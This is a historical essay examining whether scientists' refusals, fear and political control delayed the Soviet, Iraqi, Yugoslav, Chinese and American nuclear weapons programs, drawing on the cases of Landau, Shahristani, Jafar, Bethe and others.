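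Landau could have damaged the program if his group had kept quiet about the instability, because the designers might have relied on worthless numbers until a test failed or someone else noticed. This is the closest case in the Soviet record to one scientist holding something the program was waiting for while a substitute group was getting it wrong. The choice may not have been his alone, since his colleagues also understood the problem. Still, the group delivered the method. Even the KGB report, which is hostile to Landau on almost every other subject, says he carried out specific assignments "in good faith". By doing as little as possible, he probably meant avoiding new assignments rather than sabotaging the ones he had.

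Landau left secret nuclear work two years after Stalin's death. In March 1955 Avraami Zavenyagin, the official in charge of the nuclear program, summoned him and another physicist, Vitaly Ginzburg, to discuss secret work. On the way, Landau warned Ginzburg not to request him for it. Zavenyagin received Landau kindly, and Landau soon persuaded everyone present that he should not take part. He felt unable to refuse a request for occasional talks, but he told an informer that "there will be no talks". The KGB thought he wanted to leave partly because secret work made it harder to travel abroad.

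By then, departures could do the program little harm. It had tested the *Sloyka* in August 1953, and in November 1955, eight months after Landau's conversation with Zavenyagin, it tested a more advanced two-stage hydrogen bomb. Later departures are even harder to read as refusals. According to *A farewell to particles* (2023), everyone from Landau's school eventually left secret work, but so did Tikhonov and others, and by the early 1960s most of the project's leading figures had finished their work on it.

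### Shahristani and Jafar in Iraq

Shahristani, a nuclear chemist with a doctorate from Toronto, was the chief scientific adviser to Iraq's atomic energy commission. In 1979, he says, Saddam Hussein came to the commission's offices and ordered its scientists to start work on nuclear weapons. Shahristani objected that this would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Iraq had signed. Saddam replied that Shahristani was a scientist and should leave politics to him. On 4 December security officers called Shahristani out of a board meeting, handcuffed him and drove him to their headquarters, where interrogators tortured him for 22 days. Shahristani gave this account to the journalist Robert Fisk in *Iraq's chamber of horrors* (1997).

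Shahristani may have been arrested for something other than refusing weapons work. His interrogators accused him, a Shia Muslim, of religious activity, which they equated with opposition to the government, and confronted him with a building contractor who had named him under torture. The regime feared that Iran's revolution would spread and was arresting and executing many Shias. The Irish Times' *Two survivors who witnessed Saddam's brutality* reports that Shahristani had complained about this at the commission's meetings, knowing that Saddam would hear of it. The Philippine Star (2003) gives another reason, a suspicion that he had helped to sabotage nuclear equipment from France. But the Wilson Center's biographical note, *Hussain Al-Shahristani*, lists him as a political prisoner for refusing to help build a bomb, and Annika Savill's *Iraqi scientist delivers testimony of terror* also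 ties his imprisonment to the weapons plans.

Shahristani's next decision was more clearly a refusal. Saddam's half-brother, Barzan al-Tikriti, had him moved to a confiscated palace with good food and films, and asked him to return to nuclear research because Iraq needed a bomb as "a long arm to reshape the Middle East". We have only Shahristani's word for this offer, which probably came in 1980, though the published dates conflict. If he is right, he could have left prison by agreeing to build a bomb. He declined and went back to Abu Ghraib prison, mostly to solitary confinement. In 1991, during the American and British air raids on Baghdad, he escaped in a security police car, wearing a police uniform.

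Jafar Dhia Jafar, one of Shahristani's senior colleagues, was a physicist who had worked in Britain and at the CERN laboratory in Geneva. Four days after Shahristani's arrest, Jafar wrote to Saddam that Shahristani was an important member of the scientific staff and had no known history of political activity against the government. He wrote again about a week later. On 17 January 1980 an intelligence officer took Jafar away for what was supposed to be five minutes of questioning. He spent at least the next year and a half in custody, first in a detention center and then in a guarded house with a garden, a cook and a television.

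On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor at Iraq's nuclear research center. Saddam then released Jafar and asked him to lead a secret weapons program. Jafar dates this to September, but the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson dates it to early July in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*. Jafar was back at work within days. By December he headed a new directorate, to which many of the research center's senior staff transferred.

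As far as the record shows, Jafar went to prison for defending a colleague, not for refusing to build a weapon. Iraq therefore lost a physicist's work during his detention, but not because he had refused. He may have accepted the job out of fear, out of anger at the air raid, or because he wanted to do it. He agreed after a long detention, when summoned by the man who could send him back, so his agreement is weak evidence of what he would have chosen freely.

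The time Iraq lost is hard to estimate because it isn't clear that there was a weapons program to delay. *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir* (Lewis, 2005) reports that Jafar's memoir dates the quest for nuclear weapons to after the Israeli strike. That timing suits Jafar, since it makes the program a response to an attack. But *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on several Iraqi sources and similarly concludes that the strike set off a covert program that had not existed before. An article from USC Dornsife cites her description of Iraq's earlier pursuit of a weapons capability as "both directionless and disorganized".

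Shahristani and Jafar could both be right. Saddam may well have told his scientists in 1979 that he wanted a bomb, two years before anyone organized a project to build one. In that case, Shahristani's refusal might have delayed the start of a program, though there was not yet one to slow. If Saddam would have launched the program at the end of 1979 had his two senior scientists been free and willing, the delay was a little under two years. That figure is speculative and an upper limit, and the regime caused part of the delay itself by locking up Jafar.

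The loss of Shahristani's skills may have hampered the program after 1981. He had headed the nuclear chemistry department, and in 1988 the program began serious work on chemical methods of enriching uranium. But nobody has shown that the lack of a chemist like him delayed this work. Braut-Hegghammer found that a decade after the strike, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability, despite gross inefficiencies.

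### What decided the refusers' fates

Prominence did not keep Landau or Shahristani out of prison. Kapitsa told Stalin in 1938 that Landau was one of the country's two leading theorists, and Landau still spent a year in prison. Shahristani had counted on his importance to protect him. "I thought I was crucial to their atomic energy programme," he told Fisk. Being useful protects a scientist who keeps working, as Landau understood in 1953, but one who refuses loses that protection unless the ruler hopes to get the work out of him later. That hope may be why Barzan offered Shahristani a palace.

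Protection by someone powerful mattered more, but it was unreliable. Kapitsa's letters helped free Landau, but Jafar wrote a similar letter and was himself in custody within six weeks. Kapitsa survived because Stalin overruled Beria, and Holloway thinks Stalin may have done so mainly to show Beria who was in charge.

Landau was the only one who timed his refusal well. He waited until Stalin was dead and Beria had fallen, and nothing much happened to him. But by then he had already done the work the program most needed from him. Refusing in 1951 or 1952 might have hurt the hydrogen bomb program, but he had every reason to think he could be killed for it.

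Both states also had substitutes. When Kapitsa left the special committee, Kurchatov stayed, and Aleksandrov took over Kapitsa's institute. The Soviet project often gave two groups the same task to compare their results, which Kapitsa apparently considered a waste. But a second group also protects a project if someone in the first stops cooperating, though Tikhonov's group shows that this protection could fail. Iraq had far fewer scientists to choose from, but after imprisoning two of its best, it needed only one of them to return to work.

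### Refusers missing from the record

These men are a poor sample of the people who refused, because they all lived long enough to tell their story or have others tell it, and were prominent enough for someone to keep their letters, bug their conversations or interview them. A junior physicist shot by the police for the same conduct would probably appear in the files as a spy or a saboteur, if at all. Before his arrest with Landau, Koretz had spent eight months in a Kharkov prison on a charge of "agitation that led to the failure of defense contracts". The charge could refer to a real campaign against military work, an ordinary argument about research priorities, or something the police made up. Koretz later served 14 years in a labor camp. Another physicist, Matvei Bronshtein, was sentenced to death in 1938.

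Quiet refusals are also missing from the record, and they may have had much milder consequences. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Holloway says that Soviet scientists could decline to join the bomb project, and that some did, though it would have been dangerous to say why in public. Sakharov turned down the atomic project a couple of times before he began working on the hydrogen bomb, and we know about his refusals because he later became famous. We therefore can't use the recorded cases to determine how often refusal succeeded or what its usual consequences were.

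## Do fear and political control slow a program even when nobody refuses?

Fear and political control can slow a program, but they don't always. Most scientists who worked for Stalin or Saddam Hussein never refused anything, and they knew that the secret police had jailed colleagues and could jail them too. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb four years after starting a full-scale project, so fear alone isn't enough to ruin research. Iraq, by contrast, worked on a bomb for about a decade and never got one.

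Where fear does slow a program, the result can look like slow-walking, so a historian has to rule out fear first.

### Why threats work better for digging than for physics

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, the economist Stefano Fenoaltea distinguished work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care. Masters can force effort by hurting people, but ordinary rewards are better at getting careful work. He used this distinction to explain why slave owners in antiquity and the Americas managed their slaves differently in mines, workshops, fields and households, and why they freed some and not others.

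Research takes care and, unlike digging, is hard to supervise. When a problem remains unsolved, often only another physicist can tell whether the problem is hard or the person working on it is idle.

A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens a threat. Suppose one in ten diggers and one in ten physicists are idle, and a supervisor punishes everyone who falls short. Diggers who work hard miss their quota 5 percent of the time, and idle ones miss it 90 percent of the time. Physicists who work hard fail to solve the month's problem 70 percent of the time, and idle ones fail 90 percent of the time. Two-thirds of the punished diggers are then idle, compared with only one in eight of the punished physicists.

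The threat also gives the physicist less reason to work. If the punishment costs a worker *C*, then working hard saves that worker, on average,

(*p*(idle) − *p*(working)) × *C*

where each *p* is the chance of punishment. For the digger this comes to 0.85*C*, and for the physicist only 0.20*C*. The supervisor would have to make the physicist's punishment more than four times as harsh to create the same incentive, and most of the people who suffered it would have done nothing wrong. A frightened physicist also has easier ways to stay safe than working harder, such as choosing a dull problem that is sure to have a solution, hiding a bad result, or blaming another department.

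A state may still find threats worthwhile. Economists have long argued that employers pay more than they need to so that workers will fear losing their jobs. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) adapted this model to Stalin's Russia by replacing unemployment with imprisonment. The threat of prison let the state pay free workers less and invest the difference, so the labor camps could benefit the state even if the prisoners produced little. But such a threat disciplines only people who think that shirking makes their arrest more likely. Stalin's police arrested so many hardworking people that some workers may have doubted that it did.

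### The Soviet prison design bureaus

The Soviet Union mostly used prisoners as Fenoaltea's theory would predict. Prisoners dug canals, built dams and roads, mined, and cut timber, according to The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*. The main exception was the *sharashka*, a prison where arrested scientists and engineers did research and design work for the secret police. The first sharashkas opened around 1930, and for most of their history they worked on weapons. A 1949 order extended them to civilian research, and the government closed the department that ran them in 1953, after Stalin's death.

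The police typically convicted an engineer on invented charges of sabotage or spying, then moved him from a prison or camp to a design group. He worked there with other prisoners and free employees, had access to workshops and test equipment, and slept under guard. Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, headed one such group in Moscow after his arrest in 1937. It designed the Tu-2, a fast twin-engine bomber that first flew in January 1941. Another group in the same prison, under Vladimir Petlyakov, designed the aircraft that became the Pe-2 dive bomber, of which Soviet factories built more than 11,000.

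Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, fared worse. After his arrest in 1938, the police sent him to a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far northeast, where he nearly died. He joined Tupolev's group in 1940 and later moved to a prison bureau in Kazan, where Valentin Glushko was developing rocket engines to give aircraft extra thrust. Korolev ran the flight tests on a Pe-2.

These men worked under threat, but the police also rewarded them. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* describes a bargain in which prisoners avoided hard labor by working on weapons. They ate far better than camp inmates. Above all, they could hope to go free, as Tupolev did in 1941 and Korolev in 1944. Tupolev later received a Stalin Prize for the bomber he had begun as a prisoner. The sharashkas are therefore a poor test of what fear alone can produce. The police seem to have found, as many slave owners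 had, that careful work required rewards as well as threats.

Historians haven't settled how efficient this was. Shevyrin's *Unknown Pages of Scientists' Courts Special Design Offices* found that prisoners in the Molotov region kept "a high creative potential" despite brutal interrogations and years of captivity, and made important defense inventions during the war. *The Scale, Structure and Trends of Development*, a study of the secret police's economic empire, calls the efficiency of the whole camp economy an extremely complex problem. Asif Siddiqi, a historian of Soviet science, is more critical. According to David-Fox's summary of his work in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (2016), the police's mistaken belief that forced labor cost nothing led them to arrest geologists and other specialists for their useful skills.

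The aircraft show that imprisoned engineers can do first-rate work, but not that prison helped, because nobody knows what the same people would have designed in freedom. The prisoners' successes, including those at Kazan, also have to be weighed against the loss of the people who were killed. In January 1938 the police shot Ivan Kleimenov and Georgy Langemak, the two heads of the rocket institute where Korolev worked.

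It probably helped that others could check the prisoners' work. Within a year or two, everyone could see whether a bomber flew as fast as its designer had promised. The same may be true of the prisoners who built the Soviet atomic towns. The Moscow Times describes them as skilled builders, Soviet citizens whom the Germans had deported for forced labor and whom their own government imprisoned again when they came home. Their buildings were better than those built in the 1960s and 1970s. They did skilled work under coercion, but an inspector could see whether a wall was sound. Threats should be least effective in early research, when nobody yet knows what a good result would look like.

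### Hymans's theory of failed bomb projects

The political scientist Jacques Hymans applied a similar idea to whole nuclear programs. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, he counted 17 states that had made a dedicated effort to build a bomb, and found that later efforts succeeded less often and took longer. Many analysts had assumed that building a bomb became easier as the technology aged and spread. All seven states that started between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started in 1970 or later, only three had succeeded by the time Hymans wrote, in about 17 years on average. The outcome of Iran's project was still undecided.

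The averages come from very few cases. The three later successes took five years (South Africa), 18 years (Pakistan) and 29 years (North Korea). Hymans admitted that all such lists are unreliable, because governments hide their programs and researchers disagree about when a project began, but he noted that other available lists show the same trend.

Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, argued that trade restrictions, poverty and leaders' loss of interest were not the main causes of the slowdown. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts trade in nuclear equipment, came into force in 1970, but he argued that it became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, some 20 years after the slowdown began. Poverty doesn't explain the slowdown, since China succeeded despite a famine while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed. Leaders did lose interest, but he thought this was usually because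 their programs were going badly.

In Hymans's own explanation, scientists and technicians work well when managers respect their professional autonomy. A bomb project needs large numbers of them to cooperate for years on exacting tasks, and no manager can order people to be inventive. Managers have to give them ample resources, let them control how they work and win their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Managers who rely on greed and fear instead make people feel that they are no longer professionals, and end up with "bureaucratic sloth, corruption, and endless blame shifting".

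How managers behave depends largely on the state they work for. Hymans borrowed two ideal types from the tradition of the sociologist Max Weber. In a *legal-rational* state, rules govern how officials get and keep their posts, and limit even the top leader. In a *neo-patrimonial* state, the leader treats the government as something close to personal property, and officials survive by loyalty and favor. Real states fall somewhere between the two. In his book chapter *A theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency and inefficiency*, Hymans writes that a leader in either kind of state can help a project with "inspiration and facilitation" or harm it with "intrusive command and control". But institutions reliably stop the leader from interfering only in a legal-rational state.

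The distinction in Hymans's theory is not the same as the one between democracy and dictatorship. Under the theory, a one-party state with a strong civil service could do well, and an elected president who ran the laboratories through relatives could do badly. The theory also does not require any scientist to intend a delay.

### Iraq under Hussein Kamel

Iraq is Hymans's main example of failure. In his account, the weapons project went fairly well at first because Israel's 1981 air raid had wounded the scientists' national pride and they were determined to succeed. Then Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took it over. Hibbs's review of the book, *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2013), dates the takeover to May 1987. Kamel dropped the electromagnetic method of enriching uranium, on which the scientists had spent years, in favor of gas centrifuges. He also set scientists to compete with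 one another and made them repeat work that colleagues had finished.

Fear can damage a program even when nobody refuses or slacks off, as it did when Mahdi Obeidi led the centrifuge team under Kamel. In 1987, Kamel asked him how long it would take to get a first centrifuge running. Obeidi thought two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one year. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed work that required great care, and the expensive, finely made rotor cracked on its first test.

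Hymans writes that by the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had spent a billion dollars and had not produced any weapons-grade uranium. He thinks the equipment that inspectors found after the war could have yielded a bomb within a couple of years if the staff had not been exhausted, cynical and divided.

Gaurav Kampani, one of the reviewers in an academic discussion of the book (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*), disputed almost every step of this argument. Saddam had largely left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and they had achieved little. Kampani partly blamed Jafar, the project's leader, who kept his teams from sharing information and insisted on a different technical approach from the one that had already worked elsewhere. Kampani also thought Hymans had ignored Iraq's weak industry and shortage of skilled people. And he asked why Iraq had succeeded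 with ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons if personal rule ruins research.

Iraq's nuclear program had a large staff despite the shortage. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* cites an estimate by David Kay, who led inspections in Iraq, of about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers on the nuclear side alone. It also gives a cost of $5 billion or more, far above Hymans's figure. But a program can employ thousands of scientists and still lack the few dozen who know how to make a centrifuge rotor. On the other weapons, Hymans replied only that comparing technologies was a good idea. Fear may do less harm to easier projects. That would fit the argument about supervision, since a chemist following a known recipe is easier to check than a physicist trying to get a new enrichment process to work. Nobody in the exchange tested this.

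The historian Braut-Hegghammer (2016) gives an account closer to Kampani's in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, finding that scientists ran the program without interference from Saddam most of the time and made little progress that way. In 1985 they promised him a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. Two years later they knew they would miss the deadline, and nobody was willing to tell him.

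The book blog Page 99 Test (2016) quotes her description of a meeting where senior scientists heard a finding for which Saddam would have held them all accountable. The first person to comment asked whether anyone would tell Saddam, and nobody told him. The discussion went on for hours, and participants later remembered it as the most stressful meeting of the program.

When the scientists could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency, which Kamel ran. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of them. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the program began to make some progress after it had reorganized and Kamel had ignored Saddam's ban on buying equipment abroad. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait.

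The evidence from 1981 to 1987 counts against Hymans's account, because if the scientists had achieved little before Kamel arrived, he can't have wrecked a project that was going well. But fear may still have harmed the program. In Iraq, it seems to have harmed the scientists' reporting more than their effort. Saddam had no independent experts to check their claims, so a problem that a candid memo might have exposed in 1985 stayed hidden for two years.

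Kamel threatened to imprison anyone he found deliberately causing delays, but he never carried out the threat. He may have found no culprits or been unable to spare the staff. He also had no good way to tell deliberate delays from ordinary ones.

Libya failed more completely, and fear explains less of its failure. Braut-Hegghammer reports that Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s, which left the state little capacity to manage a technical project. Libyan scientists often didn't turn up for work, and the regime couldn't simply fire them because it had so few. It hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike in 1977 during a conflict between Egypt and Libya and apparently won better conditions. Staff left new equipment unopened because they worried the unsteady electricity supply would break it. Sand clogged the pipes of the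 research reactor. After a decade of work on centrifuges in the 1980s, the scientists had no results.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that weak institutions hurt both programs, but they disagree about how. In Hymans's account, the ruler or his deputy controls the scientists too closely. In Braut-Hegghammer's, the ruler mostly can't control them, because he has destroyed the bodies that would have planned and checked the work. Her account fits Libya much better, and it also fits the first six years in Iraq, but the cracked rotor fits his.

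### Yugoslavia's reluctant scientists

Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito treated its physicists much more gently than Iraq did, but it still never built a nuclear weapon. It had two nuclear weapons programs, according to *Tito's Nuclear Legacy* (Potter, Miljanic and Slaus, 2000). The second began in 1974, when Tito ordered a bomb after India tested a nuclear explosive.

By then Yugoslav scientists had spent years in contact with Western laboratories through Atoms for Peace, a set of programs through which Western countries shared civilian nuclear technology. In *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, Hymans argued that such help, which critics say spreads the ability to make weapons, can reduce that ability in a developing country because it gives scientists more bargaining power at home and makes it easier for them to leave. In a 2012 interview with The Diplomat (*Jacques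 E. C. Hymans*), he said that the scientists who stayed became very nervous about joining a weapons project, because its exposure would have ruined their reputations and cut them off from colleagues abroad. He called this reluctance a key reason why Tito's ambitions failed.

If he is right, Yugoslavia comes closer to successful refusal than any of the better-known cases. Scientists who avoided weapons work to stay welcome in Western laboratories were refusing it, even if they did so for their careers rather than their consciences. Those who had already emigrated for better jobs were not refusing, since most of them left before the 1974 bomb project began. Kampani doubted that anyone could tell whether the emigrants' motives were professional or financial, and attributed the project's failure to missing talent rather than bad government.

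It isn't clear how much talent was missing. At its height the Yugoslav nuclear program employed an estimated 1,300 to 2,000 scientists and engineers, and Potter and colleagues found that several key people still in the country in 2000 had substantial weapons-related experience. The best may have left, or those who stayed may have been unwilling. Poor organization also hampered the program. Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in the roundtable, had argued in his own book that civilian nuclear aid encourages proliferation, and he struggled to think of a second country that fit the Yugoslav pattern. Hymans answered that Alexander Montgomery's statistical tests, which covered many countries, supported him. But those tests examine how foreign aid affects nuclear programs, so they can't show that scientists were reluctant.

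### How the Soviet Union and China succeeded

Fuhrmann also raised the hardest problem for Hymans's theory. He considered both Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao Zedong's China neo-patrimonial, and both got the bomb quickly. The Soviet project was the second fastest in history, after the American one.

Hymans explains the Soviet case by arguing that Stalin's state, however brutal, had a working bureaucracy and left physicists in charge of physics. He quotes David Holloway's remark that "the apparatus of the police state fused with the physics community" to build the bomb, and that the physicists kept their autonomy inside the project. In the dispute over the hydrogen bomb calculations, for example, Landau's group reported an unwelcome technical fact and won the argument, even though Landau feared going back to prison. In Iraq, by contrast, senior scientists agreed to keep such facts from Saddam.

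In China the protection was less secure. Hymans describes a struggle within the Communist Party between Mao, who wanted to rule without constraint, and a faction around President Liu Shaoqi that favored orderly administration. The bomb project did well when Liu's side was stronger and badly when Mao's was. Hymans gives much of the credit to Nie Rongzhen, the military leader who ran the project. He calls Nie a brilliant manager who knew how to survive politically and found ways to protect his scientists and engineers from top-down interference. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, nine years after deciding to build one.

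The protection ended with the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political upheaval that began in 1966. Hymans told The Diplomat that the nuclear program then deteriorated quickly, and that significant progress took about a decade after Mao's death to resume. This can't be true of every part of the program, because China tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year into the upheaval. The submarine-launched missile supports Hymans better, since it was fully exposed to Mao's politics and arrived very late. But Kampani pointed out that the missile took nearly two more decades after Mao's death, when institutions were stronger and foreign technology was easier to get. He also thought that politics had interfered more with China's bomb project than with Iraq's, and that China succeeded because its scientists were more professional.

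In reply, Hymans said that "institutions are not destiny", and that exceptional people or circumstances can offset them. That is surely right, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. When a dictatorship's project succeeds, one can usually find an able manager who shielded the experts, and when it fails, one can usually find a manager who bullied them. A proper test would require someone to measure the scientists' autonomy without yet knowing how the project turned out.

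The 17 projects offer a rougher test. Fuhrmann listed ten of the 17 states as having neo-patrimonial tendencies, based on an index of government capacity that Hymans had used but thought very crude. By Hymans's count, four of those ten got the bomb, compared with six of the other seven. Some of the classifications are disputable. The index doesn't put the Soviet Union in the neo-patrimonial group, but Fuhrmann's description of Stalin's regime suggests it belongs there. Adding it changes the comparison to five of 11 against five of six. Hymans would instead remove India from the original ten, because he thinks it had strong legal-rational institutions in the 1960s and 1970s. That change would make the comparison three of nine against seven of eight.

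The gap is wide in every version, but that doesn't prove management caused it, since most of the neo-patrimonial states also had weaker industries and started later. South Korea, the one failure in the other group, gave up its project because of American pressure, not management.

These cases support the fairly narrow conclusion that demoralized or frightened staff can delay a program without anyone intending it. In the simple delay model used earlier for refusal, a 30 percent drop in the useful work of all the critical staff delays a project as much as if three in ten had left and managers had replaced none of their work. The drop may also be harder to fix, because managers can see that someone has left and hire a replacement, but may not notice that a frightened scientist has stopped reporting bad news.

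This kind of delay may not last, and it may not prevent the weapon. In 2012 Hymans described North Korea as barely able to set off a nuclear explosion after at least 30 years of trying. North Korea carried out four more tests by September 2017, the last far more powerful than the rest. A dictatorship can also avoid much of the delay by shielding its experts, as Stalin's did when it let physicists settle questions of physics. It can keep frightening them as long as they can safely report that something doesn't work.

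## Did open refusal slow weapons programs in democracies?

Nobody has shown that open refusal delayed a major weapon in a democracy, although it may have delayed the American hydrogen bomb by a few months. This is discouraging for the idea that workers can restrain a technology by refusing to build it, because refusers are unlikely to find better conditions anywhere else. An American physicist could turn down weapons work, explain why in a magazine and go back to teaching. In West Germany and Japan, scientists who refused as a group may have had more influence, mainly over which institutions did military research.

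### The first atomic bomb

Very few scientists refused to work on the Manhattan Project. Brinkhof's *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!* takes its title from Lise Meitner's answer when the Allies approached her. The Italian physicist Franco Rasetti also stayed out. Isidor Rabi agreed to be a consultant but declined to become deputy to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos late in 1944, after learning that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

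None of them delayed the work. Meitner's nephew, Otto Frisch, went to Los Alamos with the British team, and the laboratory could spare Rotblat by the time he left. Most of the project's workers had no chance to refuse, because they didn't know what they were building. Most of those who did know feared a German bomb. In *In Any Light*, a history of the hydrogen bomb debate, Galison and Bernstein (1989) found that virtually no scientist had challenged the atomic bomb's development before Germany's defeat.

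Physicist Leo Szilard's July 1945 petition was a protest, not a refusal to work. More than 70 scientists signed it, asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. By then their laboratory had nearly finished its work, so the signers had little labor left to withhold. Oppenheimer kept the petition from circulating at Los Alamos, and it never reached Truman.

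### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to make light nuclei fuse. Adding fuel can make the explosion larger. In 1949 American physicists had one main design, later called the classical Super. It would have used the heat of an atomic bomb to ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with the help of tritium, a rarer form that reactors had to produce.

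After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence urged the government to build the Super as fast as it could. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, put the question to its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight advised against it. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon outright, because it "might become a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Rabi wanted to renounce it only if other countries did the same. The committee gave this advice even though it thought there was a better than even chance of building the bomb within five years.

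Truman overruled this advice on 31 January 1950. But younger physicists followed the advisers' example, so the advisers' opposition could still affect who joined the work. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Rabi had said at the meeting that the government would go ahead and the "only question is who will be willing to join in it".

### Whom Teller could recruit

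Teller had started recruiting before Truman decided. In an interview for Web of Stories, he recalled that he first approached Fermi, who said he would not work on the bomb and hoped it would fail. Teller then asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe agreed but soon changed his mind.

Teller blamed Oppenheimer for Bethe's refusal. Teller and Bethe had visited Oppenheimer together that October, and Teller came away sure that Bethe would refuse. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, Bethe said that he had made up his mind independently and couldn't even tell which side Oppenheimer was on. He gave more weight to a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if their side won, the world left afterward would not be the one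 they wanted to preserve.

In February 1950 Bethe wrote to Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, that developing the weapon was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". He added that he might reconsider if war broke out.

Other leading theorists were also hard to recruit. Bradbury reported that Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'" and that Julian Schwinger, at Harvard, wouldn't come. Bradbury thought Schwinger might change his mind if James Conant, Harvard's president, indicated that it was appropriate. Conant had been the first on the advisory committee to oppose the bomb strongly. Bradbury also complained that Oppenheimer was merely "neutral" when the laboratory needed his help persuading young theorists at Princeton. A few prominent people could therefore discourage others without asking anyone to refuse.

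Teller toured American universities that winter and spring and was shocked by how coldly younger colleagues received him. Some objected to the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds. Many didn't want to deal with secrecy, loyalty checks, the FBI and politicians, according to *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a dissertation chapter on the laboratory's postwar troubles. Better working conditions might have won over some of those who refused for these practical reasons.

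John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist on sabbatical in Europe, was one of the few senior scientists who agreed to go to Los Alamos. He hadn't wanted to go, but over breakfast in Copenhagen, Niels Bohr asked him whether he imagined that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb. In an account published by the National Security Archive, a young physicist who followed Wheeler to Los Alamos wrote that Wheeler, Teller and Lothar Nordheim were about the only senior scientists to join full time.

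The strongest refusals did not last long. War broke out in Korea in late June 1950, and Bethe agreed that summer to consult on the hydrogen bomb project. He later said he had mainly hoped to prove the bomb impossible, which would have protected both sides. Fermi also went to Los Alamos in 1950 to work on the calculations. In March 1951 Wheeler wrote to Feynman that there was at least a 40 percent chance of war by September and asked him to join a new group at Princeton, but Feynman declined.

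### The labor shortage at Los Alamos

The laboratory was short of theorists, but refusal to build the hydrogen bomb explains only a small part of the shortage. The theoretical division had 35 senior staff members in 1945, eight in 1946, 12 in 1947, 14 in 1948 and 22 by the end of 1949. The shortage helped delay a series of atomic bomb tests from 1947 to 1948.

Most of those who left Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 were going home after the war and wanted to teach and publish their research. The lab also struggled to hire because the army had built Los Alamos as a temporary town and there was nowhere to house newcomers. In February 1948 the head of the theoretical division asked for more people to run calculations. Bradbury, the lab's director, was reluctant to hire them because of the housing shortage and suggested using the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, instead.

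The division grew fastest in 1950, when refusals were most common. It went from 22 scientists to 35, mostly by hiring recent PhDs. The laboratory also lengthened its working week from 40 hours to 48. Teller was not satisfied, and said that a dozen good people could be worth as much as the rest of the 400 people the laboratory planned to hire. Bradbury said the laboratory could use one or two scientists like Bethe, but that such people were rare.

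Los Alamos replaced the missing theorists in number, but not with people of the same ability, so headcount can't show whether refusal did any damage. That depends on whether Bethe, Fermi or Feynman could have done something in 1950 that the recruits could not.

### Did the refusals delay the hydrogen bomb?

In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk. Teller testified that if people like Oppenheimer had lent the work "just moral support" at the end of the war, the United States could have had the bomb about four years earlier, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. A majority of the hearing board concluded that opposition from Oppenheimer and others "did delay the initiation of concerted effort", as quoted in Time's *A Matter of Character*. A delayed start doesn't establish that the bomb was finished later, and the quoted passage gives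 no length for any delay.

Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that there had been no delay. He argued that the laboratory had no workable design from January 1950 to early 1951, so more people would not have produced more progress.

The technical record supports him on the design. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett checked Teller's wartime and postwar figures by hand and found that the classical Super would need far more tritium than anyone had assumed. In the summer of 1950, Ulam and Fermi found that even if the deuterium ignited, the reaction would probably die out. A larger team would therefore have started out working on a bomb that could not explode.

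Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach, which was to use radiation from an atomic bomb to squeeze the fusion fuel to a very high density instead of relying on heat alone. They wrote up the first half of the idea on 9 March, and Teller added the second within a month. The laboratory tested a device based on the idea, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952, less than 20 months after the first paper.

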